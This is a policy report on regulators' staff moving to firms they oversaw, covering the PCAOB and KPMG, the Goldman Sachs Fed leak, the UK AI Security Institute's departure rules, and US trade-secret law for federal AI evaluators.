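Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera (2022), in *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB*, examined whether audit firms hire PCAOB staff after poor inspections and whether their results then improve. They used LinkedIn profiles to identify 104 people who had moved from inspection-related jobs at the PCAOB to senior posts at the 11 largest audit firms. They combined this with data on 2,361 inspections, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires by improving audit quality*. Firms with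 more deficiencies in one report went on to hire more PCAOB staff. Firms that hired more of them had fewer deficiencies later, but not in the year the new staff arrived.

If former inspectors teach their colleagues to do better audits, one would expect a delay before inspection results improve, since the PCAOB inspects the work only after the firm has done it. Krishnan, Krishnan and Maex (2024), in *Does audit firm hiring of former PCAOB personnel improve audit quality?*, start from a similar idea, that PCAOB staff acquire expertise that should improve audits at their next employer. Maex says in George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024) that firms began hiring former PCAOB staff in large numbers after weak inspection reports in the early 2010s, ostensibly to learn how to comply better.

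But KPMG's illicit improvement also came the year after Sweet arrived, so we can't tell from the delay alone whether a firm improved through expertise or stolen plans. A firm that hires inspectors after an unusually bad year might also have improved anyway, and a count of new employees doesn't measure what they remembered or brought with them. The findings do suggest that a total ban on such moves could deprive firms of knowledge that may make audits better.

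The PCAOB's ethics code bars former staff from practising before the PCAOB on particular matters they had worked on, and on any other matter for a year, but leaves them free to advise a firm internally. After the scandal, KPMG told POGO that it does not recruit directly from its regulators or directly hire anyone who had worked on KPMG matters as a regulator. That policy would have prevented KPMG from hiring Sweet or Holder straight from the PCAOB, but it would not have stopped an inspector still working there from passing information by phone to a friend at the firm.

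## Bank examiners: a one-year job ban and the Goldman Sachs leak

KPMG's promise not to hire straight from its regulators is only company policy. In 2004, Congress passed a narrower legal restriction for banks, which bars a bank's lead examiner from taking a paid job there for a year after leaving the government. Separate rules impose the examiner's duty of secrecy. In 2014, a former examiner at Goldman Sachs came into conflict with both sets of rules.

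### Who has to wait a year

The job ban is section 1820(k) of title 12 of the United States Code. According to the text published by govinfo, it applies to a former employee of a federal banking agency or a regional Federal Reserve Bank if:

- for at least two of her last 12 months there, she was the senior examiner of a particular bank or its holding company, with "continuing, broad responsibility" for examining it; and
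- within a year of leaving, she knowingly accepts pay from that bank, or from a company that controls it, as an employee, officer, director or consultant.

A violation can bring a ban from the banking industry of up to five years, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The agency head can waive the restriction by certifying in writing that a waiver would not affect the integrity of the agency's supervision.

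Under the two-month test, whether the ban applies can depend on when an examiner stopped supervising the bank. Suppose she leaves the Federal Reserve on December 31. If she led the bank's supervision until the end of February that year, she must wait a year before working there, but if she handed over at the end of January, she can start the next day.

Many examiners fall outside the ban. The agencies' joint rule, *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (Federal Register, 2005), excludes examiners who make only short periodic visits, lead a review of one subject, such as credit risk, or divide their time among several banks. The agencies reasoned that these examiners were unlikely to form the close relationship with one bank that worried Congress. An examiner who hopes for a job at a bank may go easy on it, and the waiting period makes that job less tempting.

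The ban therefore does little to protect a bank's secrets from its competitors. A senior examiner who knows one bank's weaknesses can join a rival the day after leaving, as long as the two banks have different owners. A similar rule would probably not cover an AI inspector who had tested models at three developers, because she had divided her time among them. To protect developers from one another, an AI agency would have to restrict jobs at rivals of the companies its staff had inspected, which in a small industry might leave very few jobs open to them.

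### What the Federal Reserve added

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also supervises many banks. In November 2016, shortly after settling with Goldman over the leak, it widened its definition of a senior examiner to include deputies and team leaders. The Federal Reserve Board (2016) expected the number of people covered to rise from about 100 to about 250. It also barred former officers of its regional banks from representing anyone before current Federal Reserve staff for a year, and barred current staff at those banks from discussing official business with them during that time.

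The wider definition proved hard to apply. The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Should Finalize Guidance to Clearly Define Those Considered Senior Examiners* (2020) found that four regional Reserve Banks used different approaches to decide who counted as a senior examiner. None of the four reported that a restricted senior examiner had taken a job with a financial institution in 2017 or 2018. The ban may have deterred examiners, or few may have wanted such jobs.

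The Federal Reserve Board's *Revised Special Post-Employment Restriction for Senior Examiners* (2021) limits the one-year job ban to examiners who expect to spend more than 70% of their official time on one institution for at least two consecutive months and who have a leading role there. Smaller community banks are exempt.

The same policy keeps an older check that also covers junior staff. When an examiner joins a bank she examined in her last 12 months, independent colleagues must review her work on it, normally within 60 days. They look for signs that she softened her findings to improve her chances of getting the job. Such a review might have caught Cynthia Holder, who kept inspecting KPMG while applying to work there. It wouldn't show what an examiner remembers or whom she still calls.

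### Rohit Bansal's ten weeks at Goldman

Rohit Bansal had been the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's lead examiner for a midsize New York bank. The Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021) gives the fullest account of what he did next. In it, an administrative judge separated the agreed facts from the disputed ones. The order calls the bank he examined Bank A.

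Bansal started at Goldman on July 21, 2014. He worked under Joseph Jiampietro, a managing director who advised banks on regulation and mergers and had been an adviser at the federal agency that insures bank deposits. Bank A was one of Jiampietro's main clients and was considering a merger.

When he left the New York Fed, Bansal signed a form that barred him from accepting pay as an employee or consultant of Bank A for a year. Goldman's outside lawyers thought the form ruled out only direct contact with Bank A, which was Goldman's client, and left him free to work on its affairs internally. Jiampietro asked him to join an internal call about Bank A on his first day.

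The lawyers' reading seems to conflict with the 2005 rule. The agencies explained in the Federal Register that a former senior examiner may join a firm that advises the bank she examined, but for a year she may not work on *anything* the firm does for that bank. New York State's financial regulator also alleged that Bansal's work broke the restriction, according to Orrick's *State-Chartered Bank Settles with New York DFS for Alleged Violations* (2015).

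Bansal also kept getting new material from his friend Jason Gross, who still worked at the New York Fed. Gross gave him about 35 documents on about 20 occasions, according to BloombergQuint's *Former Goldman Sachs Banker Barred From Industry Over Fed Leak*. The Federal Reserve Board alleged in its charges against Jiampietro, published with its *Order to Cease and Desist* against Goldman, that the first transfer came three days after Bansal started. That transfer contained an unpublished framework that examiners were testing for judging how banks manage risk across the whole business.

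On August 18, Bansal emailed parts of the framework to Jiampietro, called it "highly confidential" and asked him not to distribute it. Jiampietro replied, "I won't." Three days later, a Goldman presentation to another client, Bank B, contained passages copied or paraphrased from the framework.

In September Bank A was waiting for its CAMELS rating, a confidential grade that regulators give a bank on six areas, including its management. A poor grade for management could hold up the merger. On the evening of September 23, after dinner with former colleagues from the New York Fed, Bansal emailed Jiampietro that there would be no upgrade. The two men then spoke for ten minutes. Within a minute of hanging up, Jiampietro phoned Bank A's chief financial officer, and they talked for an hour. Jiampietro denied passing on the rating in that call, but the judge did not find his denial credible. The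 next day, when regulators were due to give Bank A its results, he told colleagues at Goldman about the rating.

On September 26, Bansal emailed another confidential analysis to several people during a conference call. A Goldman partner recognised what it was and alerted the compliance department. Investigators then found a large pile of documents about Bank A on Jiampietro's desk. Jiampietro said that Bansal had left them there and that he had never read them. Goldman fired both men on October 3 and reported the matter to the authorities.

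### What a stricter job ban could have stopped

The table shows estimates of how each kind of information would have been affected if Goldman had kept Bansal away from all work for Bank A, as the 2005 rule required.

| Information | How it reached Goldman | Likely effect of a strictly applied ban |
|---|---|---|
| What Bansal remembered about Bank A | His memory | Kept him from using it in work for Bank A, though he could still have talked to colleagues |
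| Examination reports on Bank A | Paper copies from Bansal | Removed his main reason to obtain them |
| Bank A's new rating | Bansal, after the dinner | Removed his main reason to ask about it |
| The unpublished framework | Gross, according to the central bank's account | None, because he could lawfully advise Bank B |

A longer ban would not have helped protect the rating or the framework. Bansal did not know the rating when he left the New York Fed, so no waiting period could have made his knowledge of it out of date. He had worked on the framework and probably remembered its outline, but the text came from someone who could still open the file. As long as he had a friend inside who was willing to share information, he could get current material however long ago he had left.

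The secrecy rules already forbade what both men did. The later ban on discussing official business with former officers is easier to enforce, because a colleague who notices such a conversation can report it even if nobody can prove that a secret was shared. But that ban covers only former officers, and it too ends after a year. An AI agency could also log who opens each developer's file and question anyone who opens one without a current assignment.

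### Small penalties for the leakers, large ones for the bank

Gross and Bansal pleaded guilty on successive days in November 2015 to misdemeanour theft. Bansal received two years' probation, 300 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine, and Gross received a year's probation. Wealth Professional's *Banker sentenced over Fed leak* reports that the judge called Bansal's motive "selfish" but said the documents were, on the whole, "innocuous".

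Both men also lost their careers in banking. The Federal Reserve Board (2015) announced that Bansal had agreed to a permanent ban from the industry. In *Criminal Conviction*, the letter notifying Gross of his ban, Greene (2016) explained that it followed automatically from his conviction and that working in the industry without permission could mean up to five years in prison. According to the Daily Herald's *Ex-Goldman Sachs worker gets no prison time in NY theft case*, Bansal's judge thought the lost career and the shame of being found online would deter others.

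Prosecutors might find it harder to win such a case today. They charged Bansal with taking government property, and the KPMG rulings cast doubt on whether a regulator's confidential files count as property. The Federal Reserve's regulations define such information as its property, but a court might not accept this as proof. If a court reversed Gross's conviction, he could ask for his ban to end, according to Greene's letter. Bansal's ban is based on a separate agreement.

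In October 2015 Goldman Sachs agreed to pay New York State a $50 million penalty and, for three years, not to take on new work that would need the state regulator's permission to see confidential information. In August 2016 it paid the Federal Reserve $36.3 million. The Federal Reserve Board (2016) found that since at least 2012 the firm had lacked adequate policies and training to prevent the misuse of regulators' information. The Board required yearly training and monitoring of staff email, and barred Goldman from rehiring those responsible. By 2021 the investigations had also cost the firm more than $7 million in legal fees and other expenses.

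The section 1820(k) ban could not have led to any of these penalties, because it punishes only the former examiner. The agencies noted in 2005 that it places no obligations on banks. The regulators relied instead on their rules about confidential information and their general powers over the firms they supervise. If a legislature copied only the job ban for AI inspectors, the law would give regulators no power over a developer that hired one.

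The hiring firm needs its own reason to be careful, because it decides what a new employee works on and receives most of the profit. Suppose stolen information would help a firm win a $1 million contract, and one such leak in ten is discovered. A $5,000 fine on the employee has an expected cost of $500, and the firm pays none of it. If the firm itself would have to pay what Goldman did, $86.3 million, its expected cost is $8.63 million. The firm then has good reason to spend money training staff to recognise a regulator's document and report it, as the Goldman partner did.

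Large penalties can also discourage a firm from reporting what it finds. Goldman discovered the leak within ten weeks, dismissed those involved and reported it to the authorities, but still paid penalties to two regulators. Another firm might conclude that destroying the documents would be cheaper. A regulator can make this less likely by promising much smaller penalties to firms that come forward. That promise would matter even more for AI developers, because their use of a leaked method would be harder to detect.

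The case against Jiampietro, the manager, took longest. The Federal Reserve wanted to fine him $337,500 and ban him from banking. He said he had never asked Bansal for confidential material and that people in his group routinely received such information from client banks. He also argued that the regulation covered only information a regulator had properly released, so someone who found a secret report left in a café could use it freely. The judge rejected that argument and found misconduct, but left a hearing to decide how much he was to blame. Jiampietro agreed to a permanent ban in April 2022, according to the Federal Reserve Board (2022). A secrecy law for AI inspections could avoid years of dispute by stating that it binds anyone who obtains the information by any means.

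### Expertise and inside information

Banks, like audit firms, can have legitimate reasons to hire the people who inspected them. A former examiner can help a bank fix a weakness before it becomes dangerous, which the regulator also wants.

Bansal's advice shows how hard it can be to separate an examiner's general expertise from inside information. Before the September meeting, he told Jiampietro that Bank A's "only chance" of a better management grade was to see the regulators early and show them its improvements. Any experienced examiner might have suggested that, but Bansal had also led the supervision of this bank. The framework was more clearly inside information. Jiampietro testified that it interested him because he knew of no published rules on the subject, so a client could not have got the same text from an honest expert.

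Research on bank regulators' career moves more generally gives some support to the expertise explanation. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used publicly posted CVs to trace the careers of federal and state bank regulators, and compared their moves with enforcement in different states. More regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. Fewer would probably have left at those times if they were mainly trading leniency for jobs, so the paper favours the explanation that strict enforcement makes knowledge of the rules more valuable.

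But strict enforcement also makes inside information more valuable, and Brian Sweet's move to KPMG would look the same on a CV as an honest colleague's.

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that measures of risk at US financial firms tended to fall soon after the firms hired former regulators. This fits the argument that former regulators make firms more careful. It is hard to explain by leaked secrets alone, since knowing a regulator's plans does not by itself make a bank safer. But a bank that has already decided to take fewer risks may hire a former regulator as part of that change, in which case the hire did not cause the decision.

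## Britain: leaving the AI Security Institute

Britain has no special rule for people who test AI models comparable to the one-year job ban that Congress wrote for senior bank examiners. Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) are civil servants, and when they leave they face the same secrecy duties and job rules as officials who worked on farming or tax, even though they may know rival companies' launch dates and how to get around the safeguards on those companies' models. In July 2026, the government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* announced AISI's move from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

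### A lasting duty of confidentiality

The Civil Service Code, as quoted in *Civil Service Ethics*, forbids officials to disclose official information without authority, and this duty continues after they leave, with no time limit. The code also forbids them to use what they learn at work for private gain, but it doesn't say that this ban continues after they leave. Like the chemical inspector who steered colleagues away from a failed catalyst, a former tester who acted on a rival's launch date without telling anyone could therefore argue that she had disclosed nothing.

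Her contract adds further rules. Departmental staff handbooks are part of civil servants' contracts, according to a government written answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament. The handbooks include the Business Appointment Rules, which govern the jobs civil servants take after leaving government. A department that approves a job under those Rules can forbid the leaver from using confidential information, as well as from disclosing it.

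Some researchers also go through security vetting. Requirements vary by role, and some roles need none, according to AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. The highest clearance listed there usually requires at least ten years' residence in Britain. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality into technical jobs, so many of its foreign recruits probably cannot get that clearance. Vetting helps AISI decide whom to trust, but it does little to restrain people after they leave.

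Developers can set their own terms when they give AISI access. AISI announced on its website that it has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and the British government signed one with Anthropic in February 2025. The Anthropic memorandum is non-binding and covers five areas of cooperation, including research and testing with AISI, according to a summary in *Business Appointment Application* (2025). That document comes from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which vetted jobs for former ministers and top officials until October 2025. The summary mentions no secrecy terms, though the parties may have put some in separate testing agreements.

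Even a strict agreement of that kind would normally bind the government rather than the researcher. To sue her for breach of contract, a developer would need her own signature. Without one, it could still sue her for breach of confidence, a civil claim in English law, but it would have to prove that she misused information she had received in confidence.

### Which leaks are crimes

The *Official Secrets Act 1989* criminalises some leaks by current and former civil servants. It protects information about security and intelligence, defence, international relations and crime, including what the authorities learn by intercepting communications. None of these categories covers a company's commercial secrets as such. If a former tester tells one AI company when another will launch its next model, she breaks her duty of confidentiality but probably commits no offence under the Act.

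In 2017 the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, proposed closing this gap by adding economic information to the Act, according to Open Rights Group's *Law Commission Consultation on Protection of Official Data 2017* (2017). The text in force in April 2026 still had no such category.

Some of AISI's information could fall within the existing categories. "Security or intelligence" includes work in support of the intelligence agencies, so a test that AISI ran for one of them would probably qualify. A minister can also formally notify someone whose work is connected with those agencies. Anyone notified in this way commits an offence by disclosing anything about security or intelligence learned in that work, even if the disclosure does no damage. For other officials, prosecutors have to show that the disclosure caused damage or that the information was of a kind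 likely to cause it.

The crime category instead depends on whether a disclosure leads to an offence or is likely to. It might cover a working method for getting weapons instructions out of a chatbot. The international relations category includes confidential information that Britain obtained from another state, so it would cover a test result from the US government. The same result from an American company would not qualify on that ground.

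Leaks to foreign states carry much heavier penalties. Under the *National Security Act 2023*, a person who obtains, copies, keeps or discloses a trade secret without permission can go to prison for up to 14 years, but only if the conduct has a defined link to a foreign power. The maximum is life if the information is restricted to protect Britain's safety or interests and the person acts for a purpose harmful to either. The table applies both Acts to what an AISI researcher might know.

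| Information | Leak to a rival company with no link to a foreign power | Leak on behalf of a foreign power |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's launch date or unpublished scores | Probably no offence | Trade-secret offence, up to 14 years |
| An unrepaired way past a model's safeguards | Up to two years if the leak is likely to lead to a crime | Up to life if the purpose harms Britain |
| A test run in support of an intelligence agency | Up to two years, normally only if damaging | Up to life if the purpose harms Britain |
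| AISI's own testing plan | Probably no offence, unless it reveals protected work | Up to life if AISI restricts it for Britain's safety and the purpose is harmful |

Commercial secrets are most likely to go to a rival developer, and British criminal law protects them least when they do. The main offences in the Official Secrets Act require disclosure, so a former official who uses what she remembers in her own work, without disclosing it to anyone, does not commit them.

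Another gap in the Act is that, for conduct abroad, it mainly covers British citizens and serving Crown servants, a term that includes civil servants. This matters for an institute with many foreign staff. An American who tested models at AISI, resigned and disclosed a protected result in California would seem to fall outside the Act. The trade-secret offence can apply when everything happens abroad, but only if a British national, a UK resident or a British organisation holds the secret.

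Prosecutors seldom use the Official Secrets Act. An older House of Commons Library briefing, *The Official Secrets Acts and Official Secrecy*, reported fewer than one prosecution a year. Most charges under the Act need the consent of the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser.

### Permission for a new job

The Business Appointment Rules restrict which jobs officials can take after leaving government and what they can do in them. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* sets out different procedures for different grades.

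| Grade | Period after leaving | When they must apply | Who decides | What the government publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretaries and directors general | Two years | For every new job | Normally the prime minister, on the Civil Service Commission's advice | The Commission's advice |
| Directors and deputy directors | Two years | If a listed trigger applies | The department | A summary of each decision |
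| Everyone below | One year, exceptionally two | If a listed trigger applies | The department | Nothing required |

An official should apply before taking a new job if she has had access to commercially sensitive information about the new employer's competitors, or if she dealt with the new employer officially in her last two years of service. A researcher who has tested models from companies A, B and C would meet both conditions if she joined A, so she should apply whatever her grade, as long as the rules still cover her. The two conditions together cover the new employer and its rivals, whereas the American ban on bank examiners does not cover rivals.

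The department can approve the job, with or without conditions, or advise that it is unsuitable. It can impose a wait of up to two years. Only permanent secretaries face a standard minimum wait, which is three months. The department can also bar the official from involvement in part of the new employer's business. The Cabinet Office warns in its guidance that conditions or a delay cannot always deal with the risk when someone has seen commercially sensitive information. It also expects officials not to work in a sector for which they had regulatory or commercial responsibility, unless they can show why the job would be proper. AISI has no regulatory powers, so its testers may fall outside that expectation.

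Returning to an earlier profession counts in an applicant's favour, since much of her expertise predates her government job. That reasoning is only partly convincing for AISI, because a researcher who goes back to her old AI company also takes what she has since learned about its competitors.

The Rules impose no fines and create no criminal offence. The Civil Service Commission publishes breaches in the cases it handles, and departments must tell a new employer what conditions they have set. An employer that wants good relations with the government has a reason to respect those conditions. Beyond these measures, a department would have to rely on the leaver's contract.

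### What changed when ACOBA closed

ACOBA, which critics had long called "toothless" (Civil Service World, *Acoba abolished as McFadden sets out plans for Ethics and Integrity Commission*), closed on October 13, 2025. Former ministers now apply to the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards, while the most senior officials apply to the Civil Service Commission, an independent statutory body.

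The change made almost no difference to AISI's researchers. Departments still handle the vast majority of applications, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025). Markson's *The end of Acoba* (2025) reports that ACOBA's last chair, Isabel Doverty, wanted simpler, stronger rules and more commitment from departments. A minister had already asked the head of the Commission to report on ways to strengthen the rules, according to a statement republished by Parallel Parliament (2025).

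The Civil Service Commission has kept ACOBA's main conditions. In July 2026 it advised Lord Case, the former head of the civil service, on a job at the communications firm Team Lewis (Civil Service Commission, 2026). It told him not to disclose or use privileged information from his time in office or from roles he still held, including a seat on the Ministry of Defence's nuclear board. The condition therefore covers secrets that someone keeps receiving through a smaller role after leaving their main job. Departing AISI leaders who stay on as advisers can also keep receiving secrets this way.

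### Assessing what Rishi Sunak knew

One of ACOBA's last cases shows how officials try to judge what a person still knows. Rishi Sunak, who launched AISI as prime minister in 2023, wanted to become a part-time senior adviser to Anthropic and give his pay to charity. In its letter of September 2025, ACOBA had to assess what he still knew after having been entitled to see almost anything in government.

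ACOBA first considered whether the job might be a reward for decisions Sunak had made in office. He had met Anthropic's chief executive at a round table in May 2023, and Anthropic had attended some large events where they could have met again. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that concerned Anthropic specifically, and ACOBA concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward.

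His knowledge was harder to assess. ACOBA noted that he had been out of office for 14 months, that the government had changed, and that AI was moving quickly. The Cabinet Office was not aware of any specific information that would still give Anthropic an unfair advantage. But ACOBA accepted that it was hard to show that everything relevant he had seen was out of date. It therefore limited what he could do in the job:

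- He could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and only where this did not conflict with his time as prime minister.
- He could not lobby the British government for Anthropic or use his government contacts to help it.
- He could not advise on bids or contracts related to the government's work.
- He could not start any contact with the government on Anthropic's behalf.

These limits ended in July 2026, two years after he left office. A fifth condition, which bars him from disclosing or using privileged information, has no end date. ACOBA defined privileged information as non-public official information that he had seen because of his office.

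The evidence came from Sunak, the Cabinet Office and Anthropic. Anthropic confirmed in writing that it had procedures for complying with the conditions. None of the three could list everything Sunak remembered from his time as prime minister. He told ACOBA that he regularly met leading figures in the industry. The letter names OpenAI and Google as Anthropic's competitors but does not discuss what he might have learned about their plans.

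An AISI tester's knowledge would be narrower than Sunak's and easier to trace, provided that AISI kept good records of which models she tested and which files she opened. It would also be more recent if she joined a developer the week after leaving AISI. In Sunak's case, the 14-month gap accounted for much of the reduction in risk.

### The department's published decisions

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was AISI's parent department throughout 2025. Its published decisions for that year cover six people, two of whom went to Anthropic, but no entry mentions AISI.

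James Lowe, Head of AI Engineering, left on December 1 and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day. The department told him to avoid commercial discussions that might involve Anthropic while he was still in service, not to disclose or use privileged information, and, for two years, to check the Rules before taking any other job. It did not impose a waiting period or a lobbying ban.

Daisy McGregor, a deputy director for international AI policy, left on February 28 and joined Anthropic's policy team 18 days later. The department took her off live policy discussions at once and barred her from engaging with the government for three months. It also restricted her lobbying for a year, but allowed her to work on the memorandum that Britain and Anthropic had just signed.

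None of the six had to wait before starting a new job, and all six received the same condition on privileged information. The department specified a concern in only one case, when it told an official joining Universities UK, which represents universities, to be especially careful with information about negotiations over research funding. The lobbying condition in the same entry still contains the placeholder "[Insert Company Name]", so staff evidently adapted a standard form. A condition that named the developers and models a tester had to keep quiet about would help her more, though the department would have to leave some of those names out of the published version.

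AISI's absence from the list is weak evidence of where its staff go. Departments don't have to publish decisions on anyone below deputy director, so a more junior researcher could join a developer without appearing in any list. Entries for senior staff give a job title but often no team. The lists also don't show how many people should have applied but didn't. The Cabinet Office could publish yearly totals for AISI leavers at every grade, with their destinations grouped by type, without identifying anyone.

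### Known departures

Some of AISI's leaders have announced their plans after leaving. Geoffrey Irving came to AISI from Google DeepMind and was its research director, then its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, on his website naml.us, he wrote that he was returning to the San Francisco area for family reasons and would start a nonprofit to study alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend. He planned to remain an adviser to AISI.

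Adam Beaumont, the interim director, returned to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. The Business Appointment Rules cover outside jobs, so they did not apply to his move within government. The Official Secrets Act also lets serving officials share information in line with their official duties. A developer that wanted its test results kept from an intelligence agency would therefore need to say so in its agreement with AISI.

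Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) cites personal circumstances. She remains at AISI as vice-chair and has taken a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

The best-documented move to a developer is Matt Clifford's. He helped to build the taskforce that became AISI, and in 2026 he joined Anthropic to run its international affairs. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that a department had approved his plan to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funder that uses Anthropic's products under licence. Members of Parliament objected, and within five days of starting at Anthropic he announced he would give up the chair. Nobody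 has accused him of anything improper. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, welcomed his decision but still asked to see the department's assessments.

None of these announcements or published decisions identifies an AISI tester who joined a developer. Departments do not have to publish much, so such moves could still be common.

### Pay and short stays

The New York Times reported a £145,000 pay cap for staff below the senior leadership, far less than the multimillion-dollar packages some of them had turned down. AISI splits technical pay into a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", and contributes 28.97% of the base salary to a pension. If £75,000 of a £145,000 salary were base pay, the pension contribution would add about £21,700. A job at £1 million a year would still pay about six times the combined amount.

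With a gap that wide, a long waiting period would be expensive and would deter some people who would otherwise accept AISI's lower pay. Suppose a researcher who could earn £1 million a year at a developer spends two years at AISI on £145,000, giving up £1.71 million. If she then has to wait a year without pay, the total rises by 58%, to £2.71 million. The Rules let departments consider paying someone who has to wait, but a year at her old salary would reduce the total only to about £2.57 million.

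AISI has good reasons to hire people who may not stay. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes AISI's candidates as some of the most heavily recruited people in their field, used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Commission let AISI hire some of them without the usual open competition, through a route meant partly for bringing in rare skills "for a fixed period". If AISI accepted only people who planned a long civil service career, it would lose many of those who know how the newest models work.

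AISI attracts them with early access to unreleased models, money for research and the freedom to publish. Irving adds that its technical work can quickly affect ministers' decisions, and he thinks it especially suits people early in their careers. He also came to believe he had underestimated research outside the AI companies. He had joined AISI expecting to set technical safety research aside for policy advice, and he left to start his own research organisation.

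A short restriction on particular work would interfere less with this kind of recruitment than a long job ban. The Rules already allow the Cabinet Office to let a tester join a competitor at once but bar her from launch planning and from work on competing models until the models she tested are released. Keeping unrepaired safety weaknesses secret would still depend on her duty of confidentiality.

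## The United States: federal AI evaluators and trade-secret law

A tester who leaves Britain's institute for a developer should first ask her department for permission. An American tester generally needs no permission, but she faces a greater risk of criminal liability if she takes one company's secrets to a domestic rival. That risk comes from trade-secret statutes that apply to almost anyone, while the laws written specifically for federal staff have surprisingly little effect after a person leaves.

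### CAISI and the five developers

The American tester would work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. By November 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its agreements with developers date from its time as CAISI.

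CAISI signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and the parties have since renegotiated them, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so a tester may learn what a developer's model can do before the public has heard of it.

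All the agreements are voluntary, so a developer that no longer trusts CAISI to keep its information secret can stop cooperating. This gives CAISI a strong reason to care about what its former staff do.

Many people outside CAISI can also learn the results. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from several agencies, gives regular feedback. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security among the bodies it works with. When an employee of one of these bodies leaves for a developer, CAISI may never find out.

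The White House may have joined that list. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites two unnamed former officials who said that CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics or the industry's wishes could affect the centre's findings, while others think the connection might bring it more money and influence. The arrangement would also give political appointees, most of whom leave when the administration does, access to developers' secrets. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

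CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. If it leaves more results unpublished, departing staff will take with them more knowledge that outsiders don't have.

### The directors

The clearest example of someone moving from the American testing body to a developer is its first director, Elizabeth Kelly. She oversaw the agreements that let the institute test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and left in February 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She is now Anthropic's Head of Beneficial Deployments, according to Concordia's short biography, *Elizabeth Kelly*. Neither source suggests that she took or used confidential information, but her move shows that someone can go from running the government's tests of two competitors to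 a senior job at one of them.

Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, was moving in the opposite direction, from industry to government. He was CAISI's choice of director for a few days in April 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the Commerce Department picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. If that account is right, the government treated his past employer as disqualifying, although people who have worked for AI developers are among the few who know how to test these models.

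His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and in November CAISI still had no permanent head. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Fall left while the federal government was relying on developers to submit new models for voluntary review. The Associated Press also mentions staff departures. As in Britain, much less is public about where ordinary testers go after leaving than about where directors go.

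### Five laws and one leaver

Suppose a CAISI tester has evaluated unreleased models from developers A, B and C, and then joins A. The table lists the federal laws most likely to matter if she discloses or uses what she knows about B. All are in title 18 of the United States Code.

| Law | Conduct it covers | Who brings the case | Main penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act (section 1905) | Federal staff disclosing a company's confidential information | Prosecutors | Up to one year in prison and loss of the job |
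| Post-employment restrictions (section 207) | Former officials contacting the government for someone else | The Justice Department | Up to five years if wilful |
| Economic Espionage Act (section 1832) | Stealing a trade secret for another's economic benefit | Prosecutors | Up to 10 years |
| Economic Espionage Act (section 1831) | Stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government | Prosecutors | Up to 15 years and a $5 million fine |
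| Defend Trade Secrets Act (section 1836) | Wrongly acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret | The secret's owner | Court orders and damages, up to triple for wilful and malicious conduct |

### Whether the Trade Secrets Act reaches former staff

The Trade Secrets Act covers information about a company's trade secrets, processes, operations and "style of work" that an official receives through her job. But under the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the offender must disclose it while "being an officer or employee of the United States", which most naturally means that she must still have the job when she discloses it.

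Two other parts of the section support that reading. The punishment includes removal from office, which makes no sense for someone who has already left. And in 2002 Congress extended the section to private-sector employees on loan to an agency under one exchange scheme, covering anyone who "is or was assigned" there. Congress evidently knew how to include people whose government work had ended, but did not do so for ordinary employees. An engineer lent by a company under that scheme would therefore stay bound after going back, while a permanent employee who resigned from the same office probably would not.

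A prosecutor could reply that the section protects information gained "in the course of" federal employment, and that its purpose would fail if staff could disclose that information as soon as they resigned. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived manual for prosecutors, requires proof that the defendant "was an officer or employee" but does not specify when. In an older manual, the department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section describes the offence as disclosure by a government employee. Courts usually resolve serious doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the wider reading.

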